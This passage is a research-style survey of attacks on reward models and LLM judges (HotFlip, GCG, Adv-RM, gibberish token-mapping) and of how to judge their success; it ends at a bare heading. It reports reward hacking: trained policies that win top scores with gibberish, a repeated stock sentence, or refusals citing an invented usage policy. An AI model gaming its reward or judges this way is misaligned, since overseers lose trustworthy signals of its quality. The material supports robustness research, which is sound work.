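A program called a tokenizer first cuts a response into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The reward model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and computes the score from these lists. An attacker with the weights can use the score's gradient with respect to each embedding to work out how to change the numbers to raise the score. But the changed numbers usually don't match any token's embedding. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning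 LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason attackers can't simply reuse the gradient steps that work on pixels.

Suppose each token embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.7, 0.9) and "therefore" at (0.1, 0.4). If the reward's gradient at "good" is (−0.5, 2.0), a step of size 0.05 leads to (0.975, 0.3). The nearest token is still "good", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A step long enough to reach another token goes beyond the region where the gradient is accurate. Pixel values are discrete too, but the usual limit of 8/255 allows eight steps in each direction, so rounding has very little effect on an image attack.

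One way to use gradients to search discrete text is to postpone the choice of tokens. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) gave each position in an added string a probability for every token in the vocabulary and fed the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings. They adjusted the probabilities by gradient ascent and increasingly penalized their spread, so that each position converged to a single token. They attacked process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. The same string raised the average for eight solutions to other problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The string consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

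### Swapping tokens

An older method keeps real text throughout. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to predict the effect of every possible swap. For a reward model $R$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The estimated effect of replacing token $a$ at that position with token $b$ is

$$R(x_{i:\,a\to b}) - R(x) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a)^{\top} g_i$$

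where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. In the two-number example, the estimate is +1.55 for replacing "good" with "fine" and +0.85 for replacing it with "therefore". One run forward and one run backward through the model provide the estimates for all swaps. A response of 500 tokens allows about 50 million single swaps, so trying each of them would take 50 million runs.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from one token to the other. It doesn't, so the true changes in the example might be −0.3 for "fine" and +0.6 for "therefore". For this reason, many later attacks, including greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), use the gradient to shortlist replacements and the true score to choose among them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which examines attacks on language models that act as judges, describes a GCG attack that adds three tokens to the input. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker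 takes the 256 most promising replacements for each position, draws 128 candidates from them, computes the true result for each and keeps the best.

HotFlip can also use beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step, because the best first swap doesn't always lead to the best pair of swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average to fool a news-topic classifier. When they swapped whole words in film reviews, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, to preserve the sentence's meaning, and found adversarial examples for just 2% of the sentences. Someone attacking a reward model can drop this restriction, because the attack starts from a bad response that only has to stay bad, and most swaps don't improve it.

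A masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanked-out words, can also supply swaps. The attacker blanks out a word, uses the masked model to generate replacements that fit the context, scores each version with the reward model, and keeps the best ones. This needs no gradient from the reward model. Tamber and colleagues ran this attack and HotFlip against the same undefended reward model, with the same beam search of up to 256 versions per step and 512 steps. The masked model's swaps succeeded in 99.3% of cases after an average of 48.6 edits, while HotFlip succeeded in 95.3% after 93.8. The averages count each failure as 512 edits, which explains less than half of the difference between them.

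So a black-box attack did better than a white-box one, which Athalye and colleagues list as one of five symptoms of masked gradients. But this reward model had no defense that could mask gradients. With text, the symptom may only mean that the straight-line estimate is poor.

The amount of search also affects how effective a defense seems. Tamber and colleagues tested adversarial training on a model that scores passages for a search engine, and the training seemed much more effective when they gave the attacker one sixteenth of the usual number of tries.

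### A policy trained to attack

Swap-based attacks run a new search for every response. *White-to-Black* (2019) names this as a main drawback of HotFlip and uses HotFlip's results to train a second network that produces attacks. Reinforcement learning goes further by using a language model as the attacker, which writes whole responses and learns from their scores what works across many prompts.

Raising the score isn't enough, because some high-scoring responses deserve their scores. Bukharin and colleagues wanted to find bad responses without asking people to judge each one, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check. Let $R_1$ be the score from the target and $R_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy receives the reward

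$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, and $C$ is a penalty of 25 points. (The appendix prints −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.) Above the threshold, the attacker's reward is highest for a response that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. Below the threshold, the penalty applies, but the reward still rises with $R_1$, so the attacker can improve toward the threshold.

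Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A real exploit with $R_1 = 0.8$ and $R_2 = -3$ earns 30.8 points. A good answer that both models score at 1.5 earns −13.5. Gibberish that both models score low, with $R_1 = -3$ and $R_2 = -4$, fails the threshold and earns −28. Without the threshold, the same gibberish would earn 37, more than the exploit, and the policy would learn to write text that neither model overrates.

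Bukharin and colleagues measured success in a synthetic test where a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The target and the second model each had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same gold labels in different random orders. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacking response higher than another response and the gold model scored it lower. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8%.

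The comparison also used a stricter criterion, because two similar responses can swap ranks by chance. The attacking response had to score above average with the target model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. Adv-RM still succeeded on 100% of the prompts, and TextFooler on none. TextFooler had at least 50 tries per prompt and Adv-RM only four, but TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which rarely makes a response much worse. These counts exclude the training of Adv-RM's attacker, which took about 190 GPU-hours.

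Bukharin and colleagues also removed one part of the attack at a time, and this ablation is more instructive than their main result. It uses the stricter criterion for success, which the full attack met on 92.91% of the training prompts.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full Adv-RM | 92.91% |
| Without filtering the finished responses | 73.27% |
| With equal weights for the two models | 16.41% |
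| Without the reward threshold | 0.0% |

The filter keeps only responses that pass the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. Equal weights are a bigger problem because they let the attacker score well with responses that both models like. If $\lambda$ is 1, a good answer with $R_1 = 5$ and $R_2 = 1$ scores 4, more than the 3.8 scored by the exploit from the example.

Removing the threshold made the attack fail completely against the same reward model. Researchers who tried only that version would have recorded no successes, even though the full attack succeeds more than nine times in ten. They might also have missed the problem during training, since the attacker's reward can keep rising while the target's score falls. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in the original evaluation of an image defense, where the attack increased a number without getting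 closer to success. A tester can detect this fault by recording the target's score separately from the attacker's reward, and by first trying the attack on a reward model with known weaknesses.

### Exploits that work on only one model

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM to attack three public reward models and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward overrated text without punctuation. The team also tried each model's exploits on the other two and saw some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

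If its developer had tested the 340-billion-parameter model on a collection of repeated prompts, the model could have given them all low scores and still overrated text without punctuation.

However, the Adv-RM results probably understate how often exploits transfer. The attacker's reward is highest when the second model gives a response a very low score, so training favors exploits that don't work on the second model. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the larger Nemotron model, they used the 70-billion-parameter one as the second model. This trained the attacker to write text that the smaller model scores low, so its failure to get high scores from that model is expected.

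Exploits from a different kind of training transferred very well to other judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. The policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. These responses also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the much larger model that had labeled the judge's training data, and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark.

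Training in this experiment gave the policy no extra reward for exploits that worked on only one judge. The judge had also learned from the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, so the two models probably shared some flaws. How well an exploit transfers therefore depends on how the attacker found it and what the models have in common, and a developer who replays old exploits usually doesn't know either of these things.

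### High scores for gibberish

Adv-RM needs a second reward model because fluent text can be good or bad. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, avoid the difficulty by searching among texts that no reader would accept as an answer. Their attack puts a fixed substitution table between the attacking policy and the reward model:

1. The policy writes an ordinary response, which the computer stores as a list of token numbers.
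2. The table matches every number to a token in the reward model's vocabulary, generally not the token that the policy wrote.
3. The attacker joins these tokens into text, which is now meaningless.
4. The reward model scores this text in the normal way, together with the original prompt.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write responses whose scrambled versions score well.

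The table makes every sample gibberish from the start. Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces, and without the table the policy would write almost nothing but fluent text, so it would rarely come across high-scoring gibberish. The attacker needs only the scores, not gradients or a second model.

Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. In one, called identity mapping, the numbers stay the same but are decoded with a different model's vocabulary, where they stand for other tokens. The other shuffles the vocabulary at random. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, without a KL penalty, and tested on 100 other prompts with eight responses each. They targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of accuracy.

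| Text scored | Llama-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 answer | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One text was supposed to be a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, but it consisted of programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The Llama-based model scored it 43.75, higher than the 30.63 it gave the GPT-5 story.

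Sequences of 2,048 random tokens did not score highly, so the reward models do not overrate all text unlike their training data. The winning texts are a small fraction of such text, and the attacker had to search for them. Scrambling alone did not produce the high scores either. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 against the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of them beat the GPT-5 answer.

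A tester who fed random text to the Llama-based model would have found no errors. A tester who used shorter texts would also have missed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut the identity-mapping texts off at different lengths, the average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

These experiments provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would lead to gibberish, because an ordinary policy starts from fluent text and no table scrambles its output. *AdvJudge-Zero* similarly distinguishes two kinds of attack on judges. GCG is the stronger worst-case test, but it may find tokens a language model would hardly ever write. Sequences sampled from a model's own predictions are a more realistic guide to what a policy might discover in training.

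### How an attacker can lose the signal

An image classifier's gradients can mislead an attacker because they are missing or wrong, vary at random, or vanish or explode in a long computation. An attacker who uses only scores doesn't need gradients, but some candidates must score higher than others. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for a group of eight responses to the same prompt. If all eight get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

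The closest experimental parallel to gradient masking comes from work on process reward models. Tiwari and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by inserting optimized tokens between the problem and the flawed solution. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With 100 optimized tokens, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so they concluded that the model "resists optimization entirely". They then trained a policy on the same model's scores. Within 100 training steps, the policy reached the maximum score of 1.0 but solved none of the problems. It always wrote the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

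Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum stopped the token attack because raising one step's score lowered others. That would resemble gradient masking, but the two attacks also had different tasks. The token attack had to raise the score of a solution containing a mistake, and one low-scoring step is enough to keep the minimum low, whereas the policy could avoid mistakes by leaving out the mathematics. The experiment can't separate a misleading gradient from a harder task, but it does show that the token attack's failure wasn't evidence of general robustness. Whatever the cause, a search for higher scores that ends below its starting point should make a tester suspicious.

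Several common features of reward models could hide errors from an attacker in a similar way. An experiment with judges that sample their reasoning supports this, but the rest of the case is based on reasoning about how the attacks work.

**Tokenization.** An attacker who edits individual characters gets no gradient, because the tokenizer isn't differentiable. An attacker who edits tokens has a gradient, but the tokens may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, if the search ends with the tokens "there" and "fore" side by side, they may become the single token "therefore", which can have a different score. As with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for images, the attacker can use an approximate gradient to propose edits, but has to convert every candidate to text and score it as the deployed system would. Zhang and colleagues score their texts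 this way. Attackers who submit text and see only scores don't have this problem.

**Clipped or saturated scores.** If a developer raises every score below −5 to −5, a poor response that would have scored −9 still scores −5 after almost any single edit. The gradient is zero, and all the candidates in a swap search or a training group tie. An attacker with the weights can use the score before clipping. An attacker without them can start from a good response, which scores above −5, and make it worse step by step while keeping the score high. This resembles the attack on image classifiers that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original.

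A smooth squashing function does less harm than clipping. The logistic function turns raw scores of −12 and −10 into about 0.000006 and 0.000045, so the better response still ranks higher. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, which largely restores the small differences. But if the system reports only two decimals, both scores become 0.00 and no longer show which response is better.

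Judges that give whole-number grades lose information in the same way. Liu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9 and recovered finer differences by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each. They did this to improve the training signal for the policy, but an attacker who can see the probabilities can compute the same average. They didn't report a run with whole-number grades alone, so it is unclear how much the finer signal contributed to the exploits.

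A judge that samples its reasoning can give the same response different scores, because it writes a new chain of reasoning each time. Ordinary gradients don't pass through the sampled words, so attacks like HotFlip can't use them to choose edits. A swap search that uses only scores may keep an edit that scored well by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an edit raises the true average by 0.1, the attacker would need about 800 judgements of each version for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

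Averaging over repeated judgements recovers the signal that a judge's randomness hides, just as expectation over transformation does for randomized image classifiers. Reinforcement learning does much of this averaging by itself, because it combines the results of thousands of responses. Liu and colleagues' judge sampled its reasoning during training, and the policy still found the trick with the invented usage policy, even though the judge's instructions included a rule against responses written to obtain high scores. The researchers had added that rule after seeing such responses in earlier trials. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours, so randomness may still defeat an attacker with a small budget.

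A developer can score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score. The gradient then comes only from the model that gives that score. Suppose three models give 2.0, 0.6 and 0.5. A swap raises the last score to 1.2 but lowers the middle one to 0.4, so the minimum falls and a greedy search rejects the swap. A second swap might then have raised the middle score to 1.1, and the minimum with it, but the search has already rejected the first. This problem affects both gradient-guided and score-only searches if they accept one edit at a time.

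An attacker who can see the individual scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ can replace the minimum with a smooth version that takes all of them into account:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau R_k}$$

A small $\tau$ gives every model some influence, and a large $\tau$ brings the formula close to the true minimum. With $\tau = 1$, the first swap in the example raises this value from −0.26 to −0.10, so the search would accept it. The attacker still has to check the final response against the true minimum. Without access to the individual scores, an attacker can change several tokens at once or train a policy that writes whole responses. Taking the minimum can also be a real improvement, because a bad response gets a high score only if every model overrates it. A stalled attack therefore doesn't show whether the minimum made the reward harder to exploit or only made the search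 harder.

**Filters that return a constant.** Some systems check a response before scoring it and assign the same low score, such as −10, to every response that fails. A gibberish filter would probably stop the token-mapping attack. Every early response would fail, so all the scores in each group would be equal and the policy would never improve. The success rate would be zero even if the filter accepted some high-scoring gibberish that the policy had not yet produced. HotFlip would also have no gradient to follow if it started from a rejected text.

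An attacker with full access can replace the constant with the quantity the filter measures, such as the text's improbability under a language model, and first reduce that quantity until the response passes. An attacker who sees only scores can start with text the filter accepts and move away from it gradually. Similarly, in the lower branch of Adv-RM's reward, a response that misses the threshold still gets a higher reward if its score is higher, so the reward indicates whether the policy is getting closer.

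### Easier to defend, harder to evaluate

In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini warned that they could repeat the history of image defenses under worse conditions. An attacker on an image classifier has a clear goal and can use gradient descent to pursue it. With language models, he argued, even the goal is hard to write as a formula, and discrete text rules out the usual gradient descent. A reward model makes the goal easier to write as a formula because its score is a number that the attacker can try to raise, but the attacker still needs a way to tell whether the response is bad.

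Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, asked whether discrete text might be easier to defend than continuous images. Carlini thought it might be a lot easier, because text gives the attacker far fewer choices. An image can have a million continuous values, while a text might have a thousand words, each from about a hundred thousand possible tokens. He worried more that researchers might solve the easier problem without being able to tell that they had. He said he could find out within two days whether a defense for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

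## What counts as a successful attack on a reward model

A tester can check an attack on an image classifier without looking at the altered picture, because the distance limit restricts how much the picture can change. Attacks on reward models have no such check. Research groups use different substitutes for it, so their success rates don't all measure the same thing.

### What the distance limit guarantees

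Let $c(x)$ be the label that a careful person would give to image $x$. The usual test of a classifier $f$ assumes that

$$\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; c(x') = c(x)$$

so the tester only has to compare $f(x')$ with a label already on file. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the limit as a mechanism for "label propagation", because one known label extends to every image nearby. They add that these neighborhoods cover only a small fraction of all possible images, and that it is difficult to evaluate a classifier automatically anywhere else.

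The guarantee holds only while $\epsilon$ is small, and a small limit excludes some successful attacks. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. They changed only background pixels, those more than two steps away from any bright pixel, and the classifier got every digit wrong. A distance limit large enough to allow these changes would also have allowed images of other digits, so the original labels stayed correct only because the digits themselves were left unchanged.

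A response that a policy writes from scratch has no original from which to inherit a label. Even when there is an original, a text's distance from it is a poor guide to quality. Deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach and ammonia" makes the advice dangerous, while rewording every sentence of an answer may leave it just as good. The tester therefore needs another reason to believe a high-scoring response is bad.

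### Disagreement with a gold reward

Bukharin and colleagues ask a judge. Their standard criterion requires the reward model $R$ and the gold reward $G$ to rank two responses in opposite orders:

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad G(x,y_1) < G(x,y_2)$$

Every ordinary ranking error meets this criterion. Their conventionally trained reward model scored 83.3% on RewardBench, so roughly one pair in six would count as a successful attack before anyone had searched for one. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same loophole for images as the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier errs. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it.

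Bukharin and colleagues write the stricter criterion from their synthetic experiments in terms of standardized scores. Let $z_R$ and $z_G$ be the two scores of a response, measured in standard deviations from the average for the starting policy's responses. The attack succeeds only if

$$z_R(x,y_1) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z_G(x,y_1) < -1.96$$

The paper describes the second condition as the bottom 5% of gold scores, but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%, since the 5% figure includes both tails. One baseline, an ordinary policy trained for three times the optimal time, succeeded on 7.6% of test prompts by the standard criterion and 1.3% by the strict one. Many of its responses were good answers with a quirk such as excessive formatting.

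The strict version measures how far a response falls below average in standard deviations, so it can exclude a terrible response and count one that is only slightly weaker than average. Suppose the starting policy's answers to a prompt have an average gold score of 5. If their standard deviation is 3, a terrible response with a gold score of 0 is only 1.67 standard deviations below average and doesn't count. If their standard deviation is 0.2, a response with a score of 4.5 is 2.5 standard deviations below average and does count. The strict version also needs numerical gold scores, so Bukharin and colleagues used only the standard criterion when people or language models judged the responses.

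### An edited response that overtakes the chosen one

Tamber and colleagues avoid the judge by starting from pairs that already have labels. They edit the rejected response $y_l$ into a new text $e(y_l)$ and count a success if

$$R(x, e(y_l)) > R(x, y_w)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response. The edited text inherits the label "rejected". Let $m = G(x,y_w) - G(x,y_l)$ be the original difference in quality. The label remains correct as long as the edits improve the response by less than $m$. This condition plays the part of the distance limit, but nobody measures $m$ or the improvement, and the search may run for 512 steps.

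The condition almost certainly holds for scrambled characters. It is less certain when a masked language model supplies fluent replacements. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks how to create a generator of racial slurs, and the rejected response explains it in eight steps. The attack rewrote everything from the sixth step onward, and after 195 swaps the response outscored a safe refusal. The new ending tells the reader to check that the output isn't a slur and mentions that racist content is illegal. People would presumably still reject the response because the first five steps remain, but the edits made its ending less harmful.

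This will happen often if the reward model is any good, because real improvements also raise the score and the search keeps any change that raises it. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in a related test, which counts a failure whenever a single swap increases the score. They write that many of the swaps proposed by the masked model might be valid in context and some might be improvements. The main test is partly protected because every reward model had ranked its prompts correctly before the attack, so the difference in quality is probably large.

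A separate rule applies to inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues add an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages to the chosen response and count any increase in score as a success. Treating any increase as an error is safe, because an irrelevant sentence can hardly improve a good answer. But the rule ignores the size of the change, so an increase of 0.001 counts as much as an increase of 5, and a reward model that deducts only 0.001 for an inserted advertisement passes.

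### A response that beats a reference answer

In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiments, an attack succeeds if its text outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The editing test uses the same inequality, but with the chosen response instead of GPT-5's answer. The reason for believing that the text is bad is also different here, because the substitution table makes every text gibberish and so nobody needs to rate it.

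Without the table, the criterion would be useless, because a fluent response that really was better than GPT-5's would count as an attack. The threshold also varies from prompt to prompt, and an attack is easier whenever the reward model underrates the reference.

Success rates also depend on whether the tester counts responses or prompts. With the shuffled vocabulary, 743 of 800 responses (92.9%) fooled the Qwen-based model, and 94 of 100 prompts had at least one success among their eight responses. The two figures are close because the attack is strong. If each response had an independent 10% chance of success, a weak attack would still succeed at least once in eight tries on 57% of prompts.

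### Four hard cases

An invented example shows where the criteria give different results. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" A tester rescales the reward model's scores and the gold reward's scores so that the starting policy's responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each scale. A good reference answer scores 1.0 on both. The tester compares four other responses with this answer.

| Response | Reward model | Gold reward | Pair disagreement | Strict version | Outscores the reference |
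|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and slightly better answer | 2.5 | 1.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Fluent but wrong explanation | 1.8 | −1.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gibberish | 4.0 | −6.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference plus a sentence about football | 1.1 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column stands for both the editing test and the GPT-5 comparison. Only gibberish gets the same verdict throughout.

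The longer answer deserves to rank above the reference, so counting it as a successful attack is a mistake. But the reward model puts it 1.5 points ahead when it is only 0.1 better, and training on these scores would reward length fifteen times as much as the improvement warrants. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found such a bias toward long responses. Pair disagreement can't detect it because the ranking is correct. To detect it, the tester would have to compare the sizes of the differences:

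$$\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \big[G(x,y) - G(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

This comes to 1.4 for the longer answer and 10 for the gibberish. It requires a gold reward on the same scale as the reward model's scores, which pairwise human preferences don't directly provide.

A judge who finds the wrong explanation convincing might give it 1.3 instead of −1.2, and the pair would no longer count as a disagreement. Persuasive errors are therefore the most likely to be missed. Adv-RM's search has the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a bad response that both of its reward models overrate. When a question has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, the tester can compare the final result with the correct one without judging the reasoning.

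The sentence about football makes a good answer slightly worse but raises its score a little. In a single response this failure is trivial, and the strict version rightly excludes it. But if the effect holds across prompts, a policy trained on these scores could learn to add a stray sentence to everything it writes.

### How much the verdict depends on the judge

Bukharin and colleagues had people and language models judge their attacks on public reward models. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced a response, compared 50 pairs per method and could call two responses equally good. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B judged responses to 128 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The baselines were TextFooler and the overtrained policy.

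| Reward model attacked | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Overtrained policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Overtrained policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Overtrained policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
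| | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The success rate of the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B is 83%, 71% or 24%, depending on the judge. The difference between the rates from people and DeepSeek-R1 could be sampling error, since the standard errors are about 5 and 4 percentage points. The difference between the rates from the two language models is far too large to be sampling error.

The low figure is partly due to the rule that a judge must choose the better response in both orders. A judge guessing at random would do so in 25% of cases, and Llama 405B did so in 24%. The other 76% include every pair on which its answer changed with the order, so it didn't necessarily prefer the attacking response in all of them. Llama 405B nearly agreed with people about Adv-RM's attacks on the other two reward models, so it was not a poor judge in general. Perhaps it missed nonsense in the middle of long texts,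 the exploit that worked on Llama-Nemotron. It may also share weaknesses with that model, as both belong to the Llama family.

Bukharin and colleagues warn that language-model judges may significantly underestimate Adv-RM's success rate because the attacks can fool the judge as well. Judges can also overestimate an attack's success. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model as successful, while people counted only 20%, possibly because they considered many of the reworded answers equally good.

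The ranking of attacks depends less on the judge than the success percentages do. Adv-RM ranks first against all three reward models under every judge, but the order of the two weaker attacks can change. Against Llama-Nemotron, TextFooler did much better than the overtrained policy when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, but somewhat worse when people were.

The synthetic experiments also rely on a judge. Their gold reward comes from Llama-Nemotron 70B, which Adv-RM fooled in 83% of cases when that model was the target. In the synthetic test Adv-RM attacked a smaller reward model, so the larger one may well have scored the responses correctly. Still, Adv-RM's 100% success rate there measures disagreement between two reward models, so it leaves out any exploit that fooled both.

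### Does gibberish belong in the threat model?

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they can use. The most restricted attacker may only make changes that nobody can detect. Others must keep the content of a given original, submit something that looks like a real input, or include some required content, such as the advertisement in a spam message. The least restricted may submit anything, and Zhang and colleagues give their attacker this freedom.

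Responses in an ordinary training run also don't have to look real, since no person reads most of them. But the policy starts from fluent text, usually incurs a KL penalty for moving away from it, and has easier ways to raise its reward. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign would sooner knock it over than compute a subtle pattern to put on it. A policy's easier option is usually a fluent trick, like the refusals citing an invented usage policy that earned high scores from Liu and colleagues' judge.

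However, a policy that starts out fluent can still learn to produce gibberish. The policy that attacked Llama-Nemotron 70B began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and ended up putting nonsense in the middle of its answers. Its training rewarded text that a second reward model scored very low, which ordinary training doesn't do, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary runs. Bukharin and colleagues mention that reward models are also used to select training data and moderate a system's output. Data from the open web may include text that was never fluent, so a claim of robustness for selecting such data has to cover gibberish. A claim about a policy under a KL penalty can reasonably exclude gibberish if the threat model includes that exclusion.

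In either case, gibberish is useful for checking the attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that an attacker without limits can typically get past any defense, which makes such attacks better as sanity checks than as realistic threats. They thought this check didn't carry over directly to language models, because even unlimited attacks needed considerable manual effort to break them. Reward models seem different, since the token-mapping attack nearly always succeeded against both of its targets with no manual search for exploits. If an attack with that much freedom fails against a newly defended reward model, the tester should first suspect a problem with the attack. But if the defense is a gibberish filter, the failure is no evidence about whether fluent exploits would work.

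### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues wrote about the safety of language models in general, but problems with judges are central to their argument. In their view, research on attacks mixes the question of whether a model keeps behaving as intended under attack with the question of what the intended behavior is, on which people disagree. A typical study collects a varied set of harmful requests, optimizes an attack toward a stand-in goal, and has a language model decide whether the output is harmful. The choices made at each step can bias the result, and a new version of a commercial judge can drastically change the measured robustness.

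Researchers have proposed working on smaller problems with goals that a program can check. A study might test only whether an attack makes a model produce slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The developer then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that finds none has failed. Similarly, a developer could deliberately train a reward model to overrate any response that contains a secret phrase.

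Tamber and colleagues argue that success is easier to define for attacks on scoring models than for attacks on models that generate text, whose possible bad outputs have no limit. A scorer fails by making a ranking error: after an attack, it scores a rejected response above a chosen one. They consider it an advantage that this definition doesn't depend on the content of the response, and so needs no account of what is harmful.

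The claim is right about the score, because any two laboratories with the same model and texts can check whether one score is higher than another and count the edits an attack needed. This makes the criterion well suited to comparing attacks or defenses. But the definition ignores content only because it assumes that the edited response is still worse. If it isn't, a correct ranking is counted as an error.

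The most serious objection Schwinn and colleagues discuss to their position is that simplified problems stop resembling real threats. Image defenses that did well under a distance limit failed against color changes and adversarial patches. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading language models, a weakness that people found and automated attacks had missed.

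The distance limit was itself a simple, measurable objective. Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom is Ian Goodfellow, write that he and his earlier co-authors had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best solutions essentially optimized the metric directly and seemed not to generalize to other threat models. Schwinn and colleagues mostly blame careless evaluation for the lack of progress in those years, while Gilmer and colleagues also blame the objective. If Gilmer and colleagues are right, a reward model could become very good at resisting edits to rejected responses and still be easy to exploit in other ways.

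The assumption that edited responses are no better than the chosen ones, at least, is easy to test. A tester can run the search using scores alone, then ask people to compare a random sample of the successes with the chosen responses. If they find that 20 out of 100 edited responses are better, a reported success rate of 97% falls to about 78%.

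## Whether ordinary policy training is already an adaptive test

Many papers that propose a more robust reward model train a policy against it in the ordinary way and check whether the gold reward keeps rising, instead of attacking it separately. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness had been how long RLHF runs before reward hacking sets in.

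Ordinary policy training is arguably already an adaptive test. The policy optimizes the defended reward model's score, training starts after the developer has finalized the defense, and the policy makes so many attempts that it should find the errors that matter. If all of this is true, the defense has passed an adaptive test if the gold reward never falls during training.

### The right score and the right order

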